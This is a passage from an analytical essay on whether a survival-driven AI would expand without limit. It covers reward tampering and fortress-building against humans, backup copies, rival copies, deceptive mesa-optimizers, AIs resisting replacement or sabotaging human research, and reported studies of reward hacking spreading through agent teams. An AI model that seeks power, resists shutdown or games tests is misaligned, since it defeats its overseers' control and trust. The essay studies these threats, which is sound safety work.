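If escape would bring infinite life, every plan with any chance of escape has an infinite expected lifespan, even doing no research and hoping for luck. The AI therefore couldn't use expected lifespan to decide how much to put into research. It would have to compare plans by their chance of letting it survive forever, which is the probability of lasting until it needs an escape multiplied by the probability of then having one. Suppose a huge research programme would raise the chance of finding an escape from one in a million to two in a million,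 but would use so much fuel that the AI's chance of lasting until it needed one fell from 90% to 40%. The AI would do better without the programme. If its chance of lasting fell only to 80%, it should go ahead. Some experiments might also be dangerous, since very high energies could conceivably set off vacuum decay.

The heat death is so far off that the AI could postpone most of its research, but distant galaxies are moving out of reach now. It might sensibly collect and store matter first and do the research later, which reverses the order von Wendt predicted. Postponing research would be a mistake if a Big Rip were coming, so the AI would at least want to rule that out early.

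The possibility of escape is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI that doesn't discount the future would finish its research "pretty soon". It is a much weaker reason if the AI discounts the future even slightly, or would settle for a very long but finite life. The commenter seems to have had the finite case in mind, since they wrote that the AI would prolong its existence to "near-infinity".

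### Why consumption would continue

An AI that never had another new idea would still wear out. Cosmic rays would corrupt its memory, its parts would break, and every repair would use energy it could not fully recover. It would need fuel for as long as it lasted, and a larger store might let it last longer. It would also have a reason to keep strengthening its defences.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) presents an argument that closely matches the comment, although its AI seeks reward rather than survival. The AI is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns how its actions affect a numerical reward and tries to get as much of it as it can. In the paper's example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

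Everything the agent has experienced fits two explanations, that the reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera and stop anything from interfering.

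At that point the agent knows what its reward depends on. It can't get a reward of more than 1 at a time, so it can only improve the probability that the 1 stays there. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human damages the camera. The agent would end up competing with us for every joule of usable energy on Earth. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen described the result as an "ever-more-secure fortress" for the agent's sensors.

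The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen discussed one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Four of them concern how the agent discovers what its reward depends on:

- It can think of possible explanations at least as well as a person can.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the camera explanation.
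- It can test the two explanations without giving up much reward.

One of the remaining two is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that we can't rule out on theoretical grounds, including control of the world's resources. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one, such as humanity, in any contest it is possible to win.

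Cohen accepted that particular designs could break some of these assumptions. An AI that had only played chess would probably never consider that its reward came from a camera or a computer, and Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that doesn't have to carry out the test. But an AI with a survival goal already wants to protect itself, without having to discover that it wants to protect a camera, so only the two assumptions about power carry over to it.

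In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts objected that guarding against something as unlikely as a comet would hardly be worth the energy. Cohen answered that people feel that using energy is bad, but it's unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent. If the agent can cut its chance of losing reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it will.

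The hosts also asked why the agent wouldn't just alter its own code or memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people could still switch it off, so it would have to secure the computer anyway. He agreed that an agent wouldn't behave this way if it was interested only in its next few rewards or steeply discounted later ones. He expected two equally powerful agents to cooperate at our expense, since one comet defence system could protect them both.

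The AI researcher Alex Turner raises a further objection, that a trained agent does not necessarily try to get reward. Training selects agents that earn reward, but they may earn it while pursuing something else. Cohen replied by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing and then try to raise the score. This dispute matters a great deal for whether real AI systems would behave like the one in the example, but less here, because the commenter assumes the AI's goal.

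The objection about energy is more serious for a survival goal than it was for Cohen's agent. If an AI has limited fuel, a joule it uses to build a stronger wall today can't run its repair systems later. It would still want to collect as much energy as it could, but it might use that energy very slowly. Some dangers, such as vacuum decay, would remain however much energy it used on protection.

### How many copies would be enough

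An AI can also protect itself by keeping copies in different places. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates how fast the number of copies must grow to give a chance of surviving forever. It assumes that each copy faces the same risk in every period, that copies fail independently, and that the survivors quickly replace any copy that fails.

Suppose each site holds a complete copy of the AI and has an independent 1% chance of failing in any century. The AI replaces failed sites before the next century begins, so it dies only if every site fails in the same century. With ten sites, the chance of that is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$, per century. Over $10^{30}$ centuries, the AI would almost certainly die. The same is true of any fixed number of sites over a long enough time.

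It can avoid this by adding sites very slowly. If $p$ is the chance that a site fails in a century, let the number of sites in century $t$ be

$$N(t) = 1 + \frac{2\ln t}{\ln(1/p)}$$

The chance that they all fail in that century is then $p^{N(t)} = p/t^2$. Added up over all future centuries, the risk is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{p}{t^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,p \approx 0.016$$

for $p = 0.01$. The AI would have a better than 98% chance of surviving forever. It would need two sites by the tenth century, three by the hundredth and only 31 by century $10^{30}$. Most of the risk comes from the first century, when it has a single site. If it started with ten sites and added more at the same rate, the total risk would fall to about $1.6 \times 10^{-20}$.

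An AI that needs only a few sites could still need a lot of matter. With 31 sites, one fails about every three centuries, so the AI would need about $3 \times 10^{29}$ replacements over $10^{30}$ centuries. If each site had the mass of the Earth and the AI could not reuse the wreckage, the replacements would take more matter than all the stars in the reachable universe contain. If it could reuse the wreckage, it would need far less.

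The small number of sites depends heavily on the sites failing independently. Sandberg and Armstrong considered a case in which a fixed fraction of the copies always share the same fate. If that fraction is a half, the AI needs about 60 sites, compared with 31 if all failures are independent. If it needed the square of 31, that would be 961 sites, which is still very few. But if it needed ten raised to the power of 31, it would need $10^{31}$ sites, or about ten billion for every star it could reach.

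Adding copies does not reduce a danger that would destroy all of them at once. Suppose the chance of such an event is one in a billion per century. Five sites already have only a one in ten billion chance of failing together by accident, so even an unlimited number of extra sites would lengthen the AI's expected life by only about 10%. To gain more than that, it would have to reduce the shared danger itself, perhaps by spreading the sites farther apart or doing more research. Sandberg and Armstrong thought that in practice such dangers would eventually outweigh the chance that every copy fails by coincidence. They also pointed out that nothing can survive indefinitely if a shared risk never falls towards zero.

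Hostile minds are worse than accidents because they can choose their targets. An enemy that has found a way into one site can try the same method on the others, and a large collection of backups may attract attackers. An AI that expected such an enemy might need far more sites than the formula gives, with defences at each, or it might prefer a few very well hidden ones.

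## The case that a very large mind endangers itself

Some of the hostile minds that threaten an AI could start out as its own parts. The commenter under *Prediction* expected too much computronium to lead to this kind of revolt. Unlike a broken part, which needs repair or error correction, a rebellious part works properly but pursues something the AI doesn't want. It could be a copy of the AI, a program the AI set up for a smaller job, or an improved version it built to replace itself. Which of these would be enemies depends on what the AI is trying to preserve.

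### What counts as the AI

On the narrowest reading of "exist as long as possible", the AI wants one particular machine to keep running. A perfect copy in another galaxy might help protect that machine, but it could not replace it. On a broader reading, the AI wants its program to keep running somewhere, so one exact copy on any machine would be enough. But it couldn't safely rewrite itself without keeping the old version running, because the rewritten program would be a different one. On the broadest reading, the AI survives in anything with the same final goal, even if the code, memories and hardware are all new.

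Bostrom leaned towards the broadest reading of survival for software agents. They might swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own personalities, so a population of them would be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. It might be better to tell them apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. But Bostrom was writing about agents for which survival is only an instrumental goal. If survival is the final goal, what counts as surviving depends on the goal itself, and greater intelligence won't necessarily broaden a narrow definition. An AI that wants one particular machine to keep running makes no mistake in refusing a copy as a substitute.

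The question already arises for existing language models. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems identify themselves, argues that a model could coherently identify with a single running instance, the underlying model or the persona it presents. jeybird248's *Literature Review* of the paper adds two more candidates, all the instances running at once and the whole family of versions, and reports that changing where a model drew this boundary could alter its tendency to take harmful actions as much as changing its goals did. The hardware alone therefore doesn't determine the answer, and two AIs with the same design and the same wish to survive might disagree about whether a copy would be a continuation of themselves or a separate being.

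### When copies become rivals

Copies of a paperclip-maker share an aim if each wants as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them. Copies of an AI that wants "me" to survive have goals with the same wording, but "me" refers to a different machine in each copy. Their goals can therefore conflict, like those of two people who both want the last seat in a lifeboat.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib made a similar point about an AI that gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it gives a copy the same kind of goal, the copy will compete with it for steel. Salib thought such self-referential goals would be common, because training generally has to reward a system for what that system does. A reward for every paperclip made anywhere would teach the system very little.

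Salib's example of a self-referential goal is to maximise the metal that "AI1" bends. If "AI1" names one particular machine, a copy that inherits the goal will also want that machine to bend metal, so it will help. The copy becomes a rival only if its goal refers to whichever machine it is. Similarly, an AI that wanted the machine with a certain serial number to keep running could fill a galaxy with copies that all guarded that machine, but an AI that wanted "me" to keep running would first have to change the goal in each copy and make sure the change had worked.

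Rivals need not fight. Suppose two copies, each concerned only with its own machine, share enough fuel to keep both running for a trillion years or one running for two trillion. One copy could attack the other to get its share. If it would win with probability $p$, and the fight would burn a fraction $d$ of all the fuel, attacking gives it a longer expected life only if

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-d)}$$

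If the fight would burn 30% of the fuel, the attacker needs more than a 71% chance of winning. Evenly matched copies would therefore leave each other alone. But if whoever strikes first usually wins, each has a reason to strike first.

Two copies that cared only about their shared program would have nothing to fight over. One might agree to switch itself off so that the other could use all the fuel, if the extra trillion years were worth more than the safety of having a second copy. A copy that cared about its own machine would resist being switched off. An AI with the narrowest survival goal therefore can't rely on the safeguard of deleting copies when they finish the task they were made for.

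Exact copies may find it easier to cooperate than other rivals. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes two robots with the same code and the same experiences. Each might reasonably decide as if it controlled both. A robot that decided this way would not attack, because it would expect the other to attack too. Salib also suggested that AIs might cooperate by showing one another their code or by predicting what an exact copy would do. But copies have different experiences as soon as they occupy different places, and after a million years they may no longer predict each other well.

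Bostrom described another way to make agreements hold. An agent could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others check that it had done so. This would give an AI that wanted only to survive a second goal, but it might accept the change if a secure truce made its machine likely to last longer.

### Parts with aims of their own

An AI that regards all its copies as itself still has to divide up its thinking. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that builds houses and sets up a part to plan the stairs. If the part cares only about stairs, it may design a fine staircase that ruins the house, so it ought to care about stairs as part of a house. But if it had to consider everything that matters in a house, it would repeat the whole agent's work. The part needs a simpler aim that still serves the main one.

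This is difficult because the AI usually judges its parts by some measure of their success, so it may reward a part for convincing the rest of the system that it has done its job, even if it hasn't. Suppose an AI tells one of its parts to keep the number of comet alarms low, hoping that the part will deflect comets. The part could reach its target more easily by disconnecting the alarms.

An AI might avoid such mistakes in parts it designs deliberately. *Embedded Agency* expresses more concern about parts that the AI finds by searching. When an AI doesn't know how to solve a problem, it can search an enormous range of programs for one that performs well. The winning program may itself search for ways to achieve something. The survey calls such a program a "mesa-optimizer" and the search that found it the "base optimizer."

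The program's aim only has to produce good results in the cases tested during the search. A search for something that makes pizza might find a program that likes kneading dough and chopping vegetables. It would make pizza as long as those activities led to pizza, and perhaps do something else when they didn't. Evolution, the closest real example, selected our ancestors for reproducing successfully but produced people who want all sorts of other things.

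A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation could also pass every test so that the AI would keep it, and then pursue its own aim. *Embedded Agency* uses a simplified problem to explain why testing alone may never expose it. Suppose we want a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among all programs of length $n$ that eventually print a 0, let $B(n)$ be the longest time that any of them takes to do so. To be certain about a random program of that length without reading its code, we would have to watch it print $B(n)$ 1s. Unfortunately, $B(n)$ grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging doesn't help much. There are about $2^n$ programs of length $n$, and even if all the others were easy to judge, the average wait would be about

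$$\frac{B(n)}{2^n}$$

which also grows faster than any computable function.

The argument assumes that the AI can't understand its own code. An AI that could read its programs might see at once that one of them contained an instruction to print a 0. So the danger depends on whether the AI can keep understanding its programs as its searches find more complex ones.

This is the best support I know of for the commenter's claim about size, because a larger computer can search a wider range of programs and is more likely to find capable ones with the wrong aims. According to *Embedded Agency*, a system's own searches won't produce adversaries until they are powerful enough. An AI could therefore run safely for a long time and then produce such an adversary after it expands.

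Growth could also upset the balance between an agent's parts. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses them to judge its own performance. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to deceive the first than to perform well. The survey concludes that an agent shouldn't rely on outsmarting its own parts unless it has a strong reason to think it always can.

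The danger in these examples depends on the power of a search or the relative strength of two planners. A planet-sized computer that only stored star maps would not produce mesa-optimizers, but a much smaller machine that searched for new programs might.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Omohundro and Bostrom expected most capable AIs to want greater intelligence. Salib argued that many would avoid it, for the same reasons that people fear superintelligence. A very capable AI could have almost any goal, and it would probably want power and resources whatever that goal was. It would also be hard to reliably give it a particular goal. An AI considering building something smarter than itself would face these problems too.

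Salib began with a paperclip-making AI that builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The new AI starts taking apart its maker's hardware, and the maker is too weak to stop it. Giving the new AI the goal of making its own paperclips would create the kind of rival described earlier. Salib therefore considered having both AIs train on exactly the same scoring function, stored in the same place, so that neither can score without the other.

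Even this might not give them the same goal, because an AI can learn to care about something that went along with a high score in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Salib imagined that the first AI, trained to make paperclips, comes to care about bending metal. Its successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but that doesn't satisfy the first AI, which cares about bending.

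Salib also described a real case in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which needed a key. The training environment always had more chests than keys, and the AI learned to collect every key. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Likewise, an AI trained to keep itself running might come to value an uninterrupted power supply, while its successor came to value an intact memory. Each could sacrifice what the other was trying to preserve.

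Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and making sure that an improved AI shares its goals. Salib expected them to arrive in that order. Most people can understand why a smarter AI might be dangerous, but few can do advanced AI research, and nobody knew how to reliably give a very capable AI the goals they wanted. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger before it knew how to avoid it, and would stop improving itself. Salib predicted that AI ability would level off at about that point, at least if the choice were left to AIs.

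If an AI learned to improve itself before it recognised the danger, it would stop later, when it was more capable. If it learned to pass on its goals before it learned to improve itself, it would have no reason to stop. Salib considered that unlikely, because if passing on goals were easier than improving AI, people would probably have managed it already.

On Salib's account, the AI pauses until it can trust its successor. The pause would be permanent only if the problem of making a trustworthy successor had no solution, or became harder each time the AI solved it. The pause would also depend on what the AI considered itself to be. An AI with a final goal other than survival might gladly let a reliable successor replace it, as Salib noted. So might an AI that regarded any system with its goal as a continuation of itself. An AI that wanted its present machine or program to continue could not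 accept replacement even by a perfectly loyal successor, though it might welcome one as a guard.

### Small steps, proofs and pressure

Soares and Yudkowsky took the opposite view in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of their book's companion. They expected AIs that could improve themselves to do so, but pointed out that an AI could want to change itself without wanting the changes we would like.

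Such an AI might reduce the risk by making small changes, testing each one and saving a backup. But Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, replied that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore the backup. He added that an AI might be able to predict a change in its goals just before it happened, but perhaps only if it could already interpret its own workings. An unchanged older version could instead decide whether to restore the backup, but it would then have to restrain a more capable mind, a position that *Embedded Agency* advises an agent to avoid.

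Small risks can also add up. If each upgrade has a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the AI's goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of lasting through a million upgrades. To have a 99% chance of keeping it through a trillion, the AI would need to reduce the risk to about one in a hundred trillion per upgrade. Alternatively, it could stop upgrading once it was good enough at surviving. If intelligence has a practical limit, it might need only a few dozen upgrades.

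Mathematical proof might prevent the errors altogether. *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, an essay about self-modifying AI, describes a computer inside a simple artificial universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The computer has a description of this universe, including itself. It looks for a proof that a certain output will achieve its goal, and acts only when it finds one. It might build sensors or even another AI, but only as part of a plan it has proved will achieve the original goal.

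A reader of the essay objected that if the AI built a slightly flawed successor, and that successor made a small mistake of its own, the result could be disaster after a trillion steps. The writer replied that a proof stays true after a trillion steps, but admitted that unknown physics could still ruin everything. The computer in the artificial universe knows all the laws of physics there, whereas a real AI could prove only that its successor would behave well if the AI's theory of physics was correct.

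Proofs about other minds also run into a difficulty in logic. Löb's theorem concerns formal systems in which an agent can prove statements about what the system itself can prove. Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$". The theorem says that

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } \vdash P$$

where $\vdash$ means that the system can prove what follows. Suppose an AI could prove, for every statement $P$, that a proof of $P$ by its successor would make $P$ true. If the successor used the same system, the AI could then prove every statement, including false ones. It therefore can't use this simple argument to justify trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. *Embedded Agency* reports that researchers had found only partial ways around the problem, for limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough result instead of the best possible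 one. An AI might still have strong evidence that its successor was safe.

A simple goal could make the successor easier to check. One participant in *truepath's shortform*, a discussion thread, suggested that AIs with simple goals might solve this problem sooner and improve themselves quickly. Another doubted that this was consistent with the usual arguments that the problem is hard. Both could be right about different designs. A goal such as "Keep the machine with this serial number running" might be fairly easy to copy if it were a line of code. But if the AI had learned the goal in training, the goal might be spread across billions of numbers, and the AI would have to find it before copying it.

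Other improvements would leave the AI's goals alone. It could buy faster processors, collect better data or build narrow tools that did no planning of their own. Salib granted that better hardware was a fairly low-risk improvement, although a mind that ran much faster might come to behave differently. This exception is important here because computronium is hardware. Salib's argument gives an AI a reason not to build a new kind of mind, but only a weak reason not to run its present mind on more chips. The extra chips would endanger the AI if it used them to run rival copies of itself or very powerful searches.

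An AI with enemies might also accept a risk that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it has a 40% chance of surviving a conflict without an upgrade. The upgrade would raise that to 80%, but would also have a 10% chance of replacing its goal. Upgrading gives it a 72% chance of surviving with its goal intact, so it should upgrade. If it already had a 99% chance of surviving without the upgrade, the same risk would lower its chances. Salib's argument therefore applies best to an AI that has already defeated its rivals.

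People may make the decision before that point. A participant in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier*, another online discussion, argued that if AIs become able to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. Salib thought a few reluctant AIs might prevent this by coordinating with one another and sabotaging human research. Either way, an AI that later had the universe to itself might already be the result of many upgrades it would not have chosen.

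Bostrom noticed part of the problem in a 2012 footnote, where he suggested that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it from within or make a breakup more destructive. A world government, for instance, might avoid a technology that would help rebels, even if it had good uses, or one that would make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce. The self-copying probes that let the AI expand using so few resources in Bostrom's argument could be such a technology. If one turned against the AI, it could build an army from the material around any star.

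### What groups of AI agents have done

Two studies from November 2026 tested what happens when many copies of one AI model work together. Neither involved an AI with a survival goal, but both showed that copies can behave differently in a group than they do alone.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) described 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

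When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule were the same in both cases. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and the effect was weaker in some others. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

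Checking the work did not reliably stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Von Wendt had proposed double-checking as a defence against revolt, but this result suggests that a checker must also keep the other parts from copying the cheats it rejects. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats would help. In one experiment with a single cheater in the record, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat.

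Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

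In a separate comparison, where the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. A bigger team was therefore barely more likely to start cheating without a bad example to follow. The danger rose when many agents could see such an example. A very large mind would have more places for one to appear, but it could also limit which parts saw one another's work.

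Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a failure that can occur without any agent rebelling. They compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping average spending per patient below \$1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

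Programs built by teams caught fewer sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap did not always grow with ability. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

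To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. In teams, each coder looked after its own piece, and none took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or notice that it would harm patients, and if they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The link was weaker on the news task.

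Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. This is a reason for an AI made of many parts to give one part authority over the others, though a safety lead with the wrong aim could do more damage than any other part.

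Both studies show that identical programs don't always form a united group, but neither measures how likely a part of a superintelligence would be to revolt. Vaid's agents broke a rule to pass a test, but none tried to take control of its team. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, all working towards a shared goal, and did not compare teams of different sizes. In both studies, the agents could learn about one another only through messages and shared files, whereas a single mind might be able to inspect its parts directly and rebuild any that went wrong.

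### What would have to stay small

These arguments suggest a limit on the number of independent decision-makers, meaning parts that can make plans and act on them without approval. A simple model shows how such a limit could arise. Suppose an AI has $N$ decision-makers. More of them make it safer against outside dangers, which have a chance $A/N$ of destroying it each century. Each decision-maker also has a chance $q$ per century of revolting, and each revolt has a chance $f$ of destroying the AI. As long as all these chances are small, the total hazard is roughly

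$$h(N) = \frac{A}{N} + qfN$$

and it is lowest when

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{A}{qf}}$$

If $A$ is one in a thousand, $q$ is one in a million and $f$ is one in a billion, the best number of decision-makers is a million, and the hazard is about two in a billion per century. With one decision-maker for each of the $10^{21}$ stars in the reachable universe, the AI would face about $10^{15}$ revolts per century and would almost certainly not survive the first century. If better safeguards made each revolt a hundred times less likely to succeed, the best number would rise only tenfold, to ten million.

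This supports the commenter only if $f$ stays the same as the AI grows. A rebel in a larger AI would face more loyal parts, so $f$ might fall. If doubling the number of decision-makers made each revolt less than half as likely to succeed, the total danger from revolt would fall with size, and the limit would disappear. If revolts spread from part to part, as cheating did in Vaid's networks, $f$ might rise instead. Identical copies might all revolt for the same reason.

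The formula doesn't include the amount of matter. A tank of hydrogen or a shell of iron can't form a plan, so an AI could keep a million decision-makers and still own every galaxy within reach, about 20,000 per decision-maker. The formula also doesn't rule out large computers that only do calculations the AI fully understands. The commenter's AI, which uses up the universe but is wary of too much computronium, is therefore consistent.

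However, it may be hard to collect that much matter without many more decision-makers, because signals take so long to cross a galaxy that machines near distant stars would have to act without instructions. Those machines might still be very simple. Bacteria gather resources and multiply without planning, and an AI might design probes that did little more than collect hydrogen and wait. Simpler probes would cope worse with surprises, so the AI would have to decide how much matter it was willing to lose in order to have fewer minds that could turn on it.

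The stores would also make a revolt more dangerous, because a rebel that captured one could use it to build weapons or more rebels. The AI could reduce this risk by storing matter in forms that are slow to use, just as Bostrom's world government would avoid technologies that help rebels. But the AI would then also take longer to use the matter in its own defence.

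## The case that a simple goal does not require taking everything

An AI might also stay small because its goal gives it no reason to grow. Several philosophers have criticized the argument that seems to rule this out. Most of them argue that nobody has yet shown that a superintelligence would try to take everything, without predicting that it would be modest.

### Useful, wanted and wanted without limit

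Bostrom defined instrumental convergence as a claim with a consequence attached: some things would help with most goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated the two parts and added a third claim that warnings about AI need:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
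- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many goals, but would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) gives a different reason for not pursuing something useful. Being a billionaire would help with most of what Gallow wants, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. An AI that wanted only to survive would not have Thorstad's moral reasons for restraint, but it would still have to spend time and effort acquiring resources, and it might fail.

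Even the third claim does not imply von Wendt's prediction about the reachable universe, because an AI could disempower humanity without leaving the solar system.

### Misaligned goals and counted goals

A common informal argument for the third claim is that it is hard to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and that if developers release misaligned AIs, some of them will seek power without limit. Thorstad replied that this argument requires a much stronger kind of misalignment than the evidence supports. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or have some other goal that could easily outweigh that concern. Thorstad called the second possibility "rapid swamping".

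The usual examples involve simple systems or crude instructions. One agent lost points for every dry tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that had to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test drugs on people. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence against the idea that a capable AI would misunderstand its instructions. It is weaker evidence about an AI that understood them but had a different goal, because such an AI would have good reason to give the same answer.

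Other researchers have tried to prove that AIs would seek power. Thorstad concentrated on a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues, which works by counting goals. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If we rank the four states in every possible order, the shutdown state comes first in a quarter of the rankings. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result. Under certain conditions, an option that opens up more possible futures is best for at least as many goals as one that opens up fewer. This holds however much the agent discounts the future, as long as the future's total value stays finite. They also conjectured that agents that hardly discount the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

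Thorstad pointed out that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and that the conjecture about resources needs a separate argument. In the theorem, an agent has more power if it is in a better position to achieve its goals. An AI that wanted to save whales would seek power in that sense without threatening anyone.

Counting goals can also give odd results. Thorstad imagined replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. These states might differ in how many sheep the agent counts. With 97 such states and three outside, Dreamland contains the best state in 97% of rankings, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there and stay. If so, we could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if the reasoning fails because a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, then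 counting states isn't a good guide to what an agent would do.

The number of possible goals also doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. The opposite preference is possible, but a slightly different upbringing probably wouldn't have given it to him. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most of the possible preferences are criminal, but Thorstad is no more likely to have them.

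*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that, without substantial further assumptions, instrumental convergence does not much support the claim that AIs would be catastrophically difficult to shut down. Sharadin (2024) questions an earlier step in the argument, the idea that some means "promote" a wide range of goals, and argues that accounts of promotion undermine the argument's frightening conclusions.

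### What an AI with random desires would do

Gallow granted that a superintelligence might want anything and asked what it would do if its desires were random. Gallow's imaginary AI, Sia, is perfectly rational, and we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another. If Sia wanted only to fetch a quart of milk as quickly as possible, stopping to acquire resources would be irrational, because it would delay the milk.

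Gallow proved that in a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would give it a galaxy. With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those with more predictable results. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities were about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia has two more biases when it makes a series of decisions. It will often keep its present desires, because a later self with different desires might choose something that Sia doesn't want now. It also tends to keep its options open. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If every ranking is equally likely, the first prize is its favourite one time in ten, so it waits the other nine.

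An AI that favours keeping its options open can still risk its survival. Gallow imagined offering Sia, an AI with random desires, a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If Sia plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

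The result about single decisions is less damaging than it looks, because people who expect AIs to collect resources expect them to use those resources in later decisions. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, offered a better reply that makes no assumption about how likely different goals are. If a goal takes any time to achieve, shutting the AI down before it has finished makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, however many other goals would favour shutdown. But Clark conceded that we can't predict what an AI will do from the direction of an incentive without its size. An AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown and a stronger reason not to do what avoiding it would require.

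### When power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to preserve what was right in the older argument. The paper was partly a reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney defined power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

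"Wider" could mean several things, so Tarsney tried four definitions. Each compares two situations by which one an agent with random goals would choose. Under the last two, we can relabel the outcomes, so that control over one thing counts as much as equal control over another.

| A gives more power than B if it offers | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| every lottery B offers, and others | is more likely to choose A |
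| every lottery B offers, with room to improve on each in any direction | is almost certain to choose A |
| every lottery B offers after relabelling, and others | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| every lottery B offers after relabelling, with room to improve on each in any direction | is more likely to choose A |

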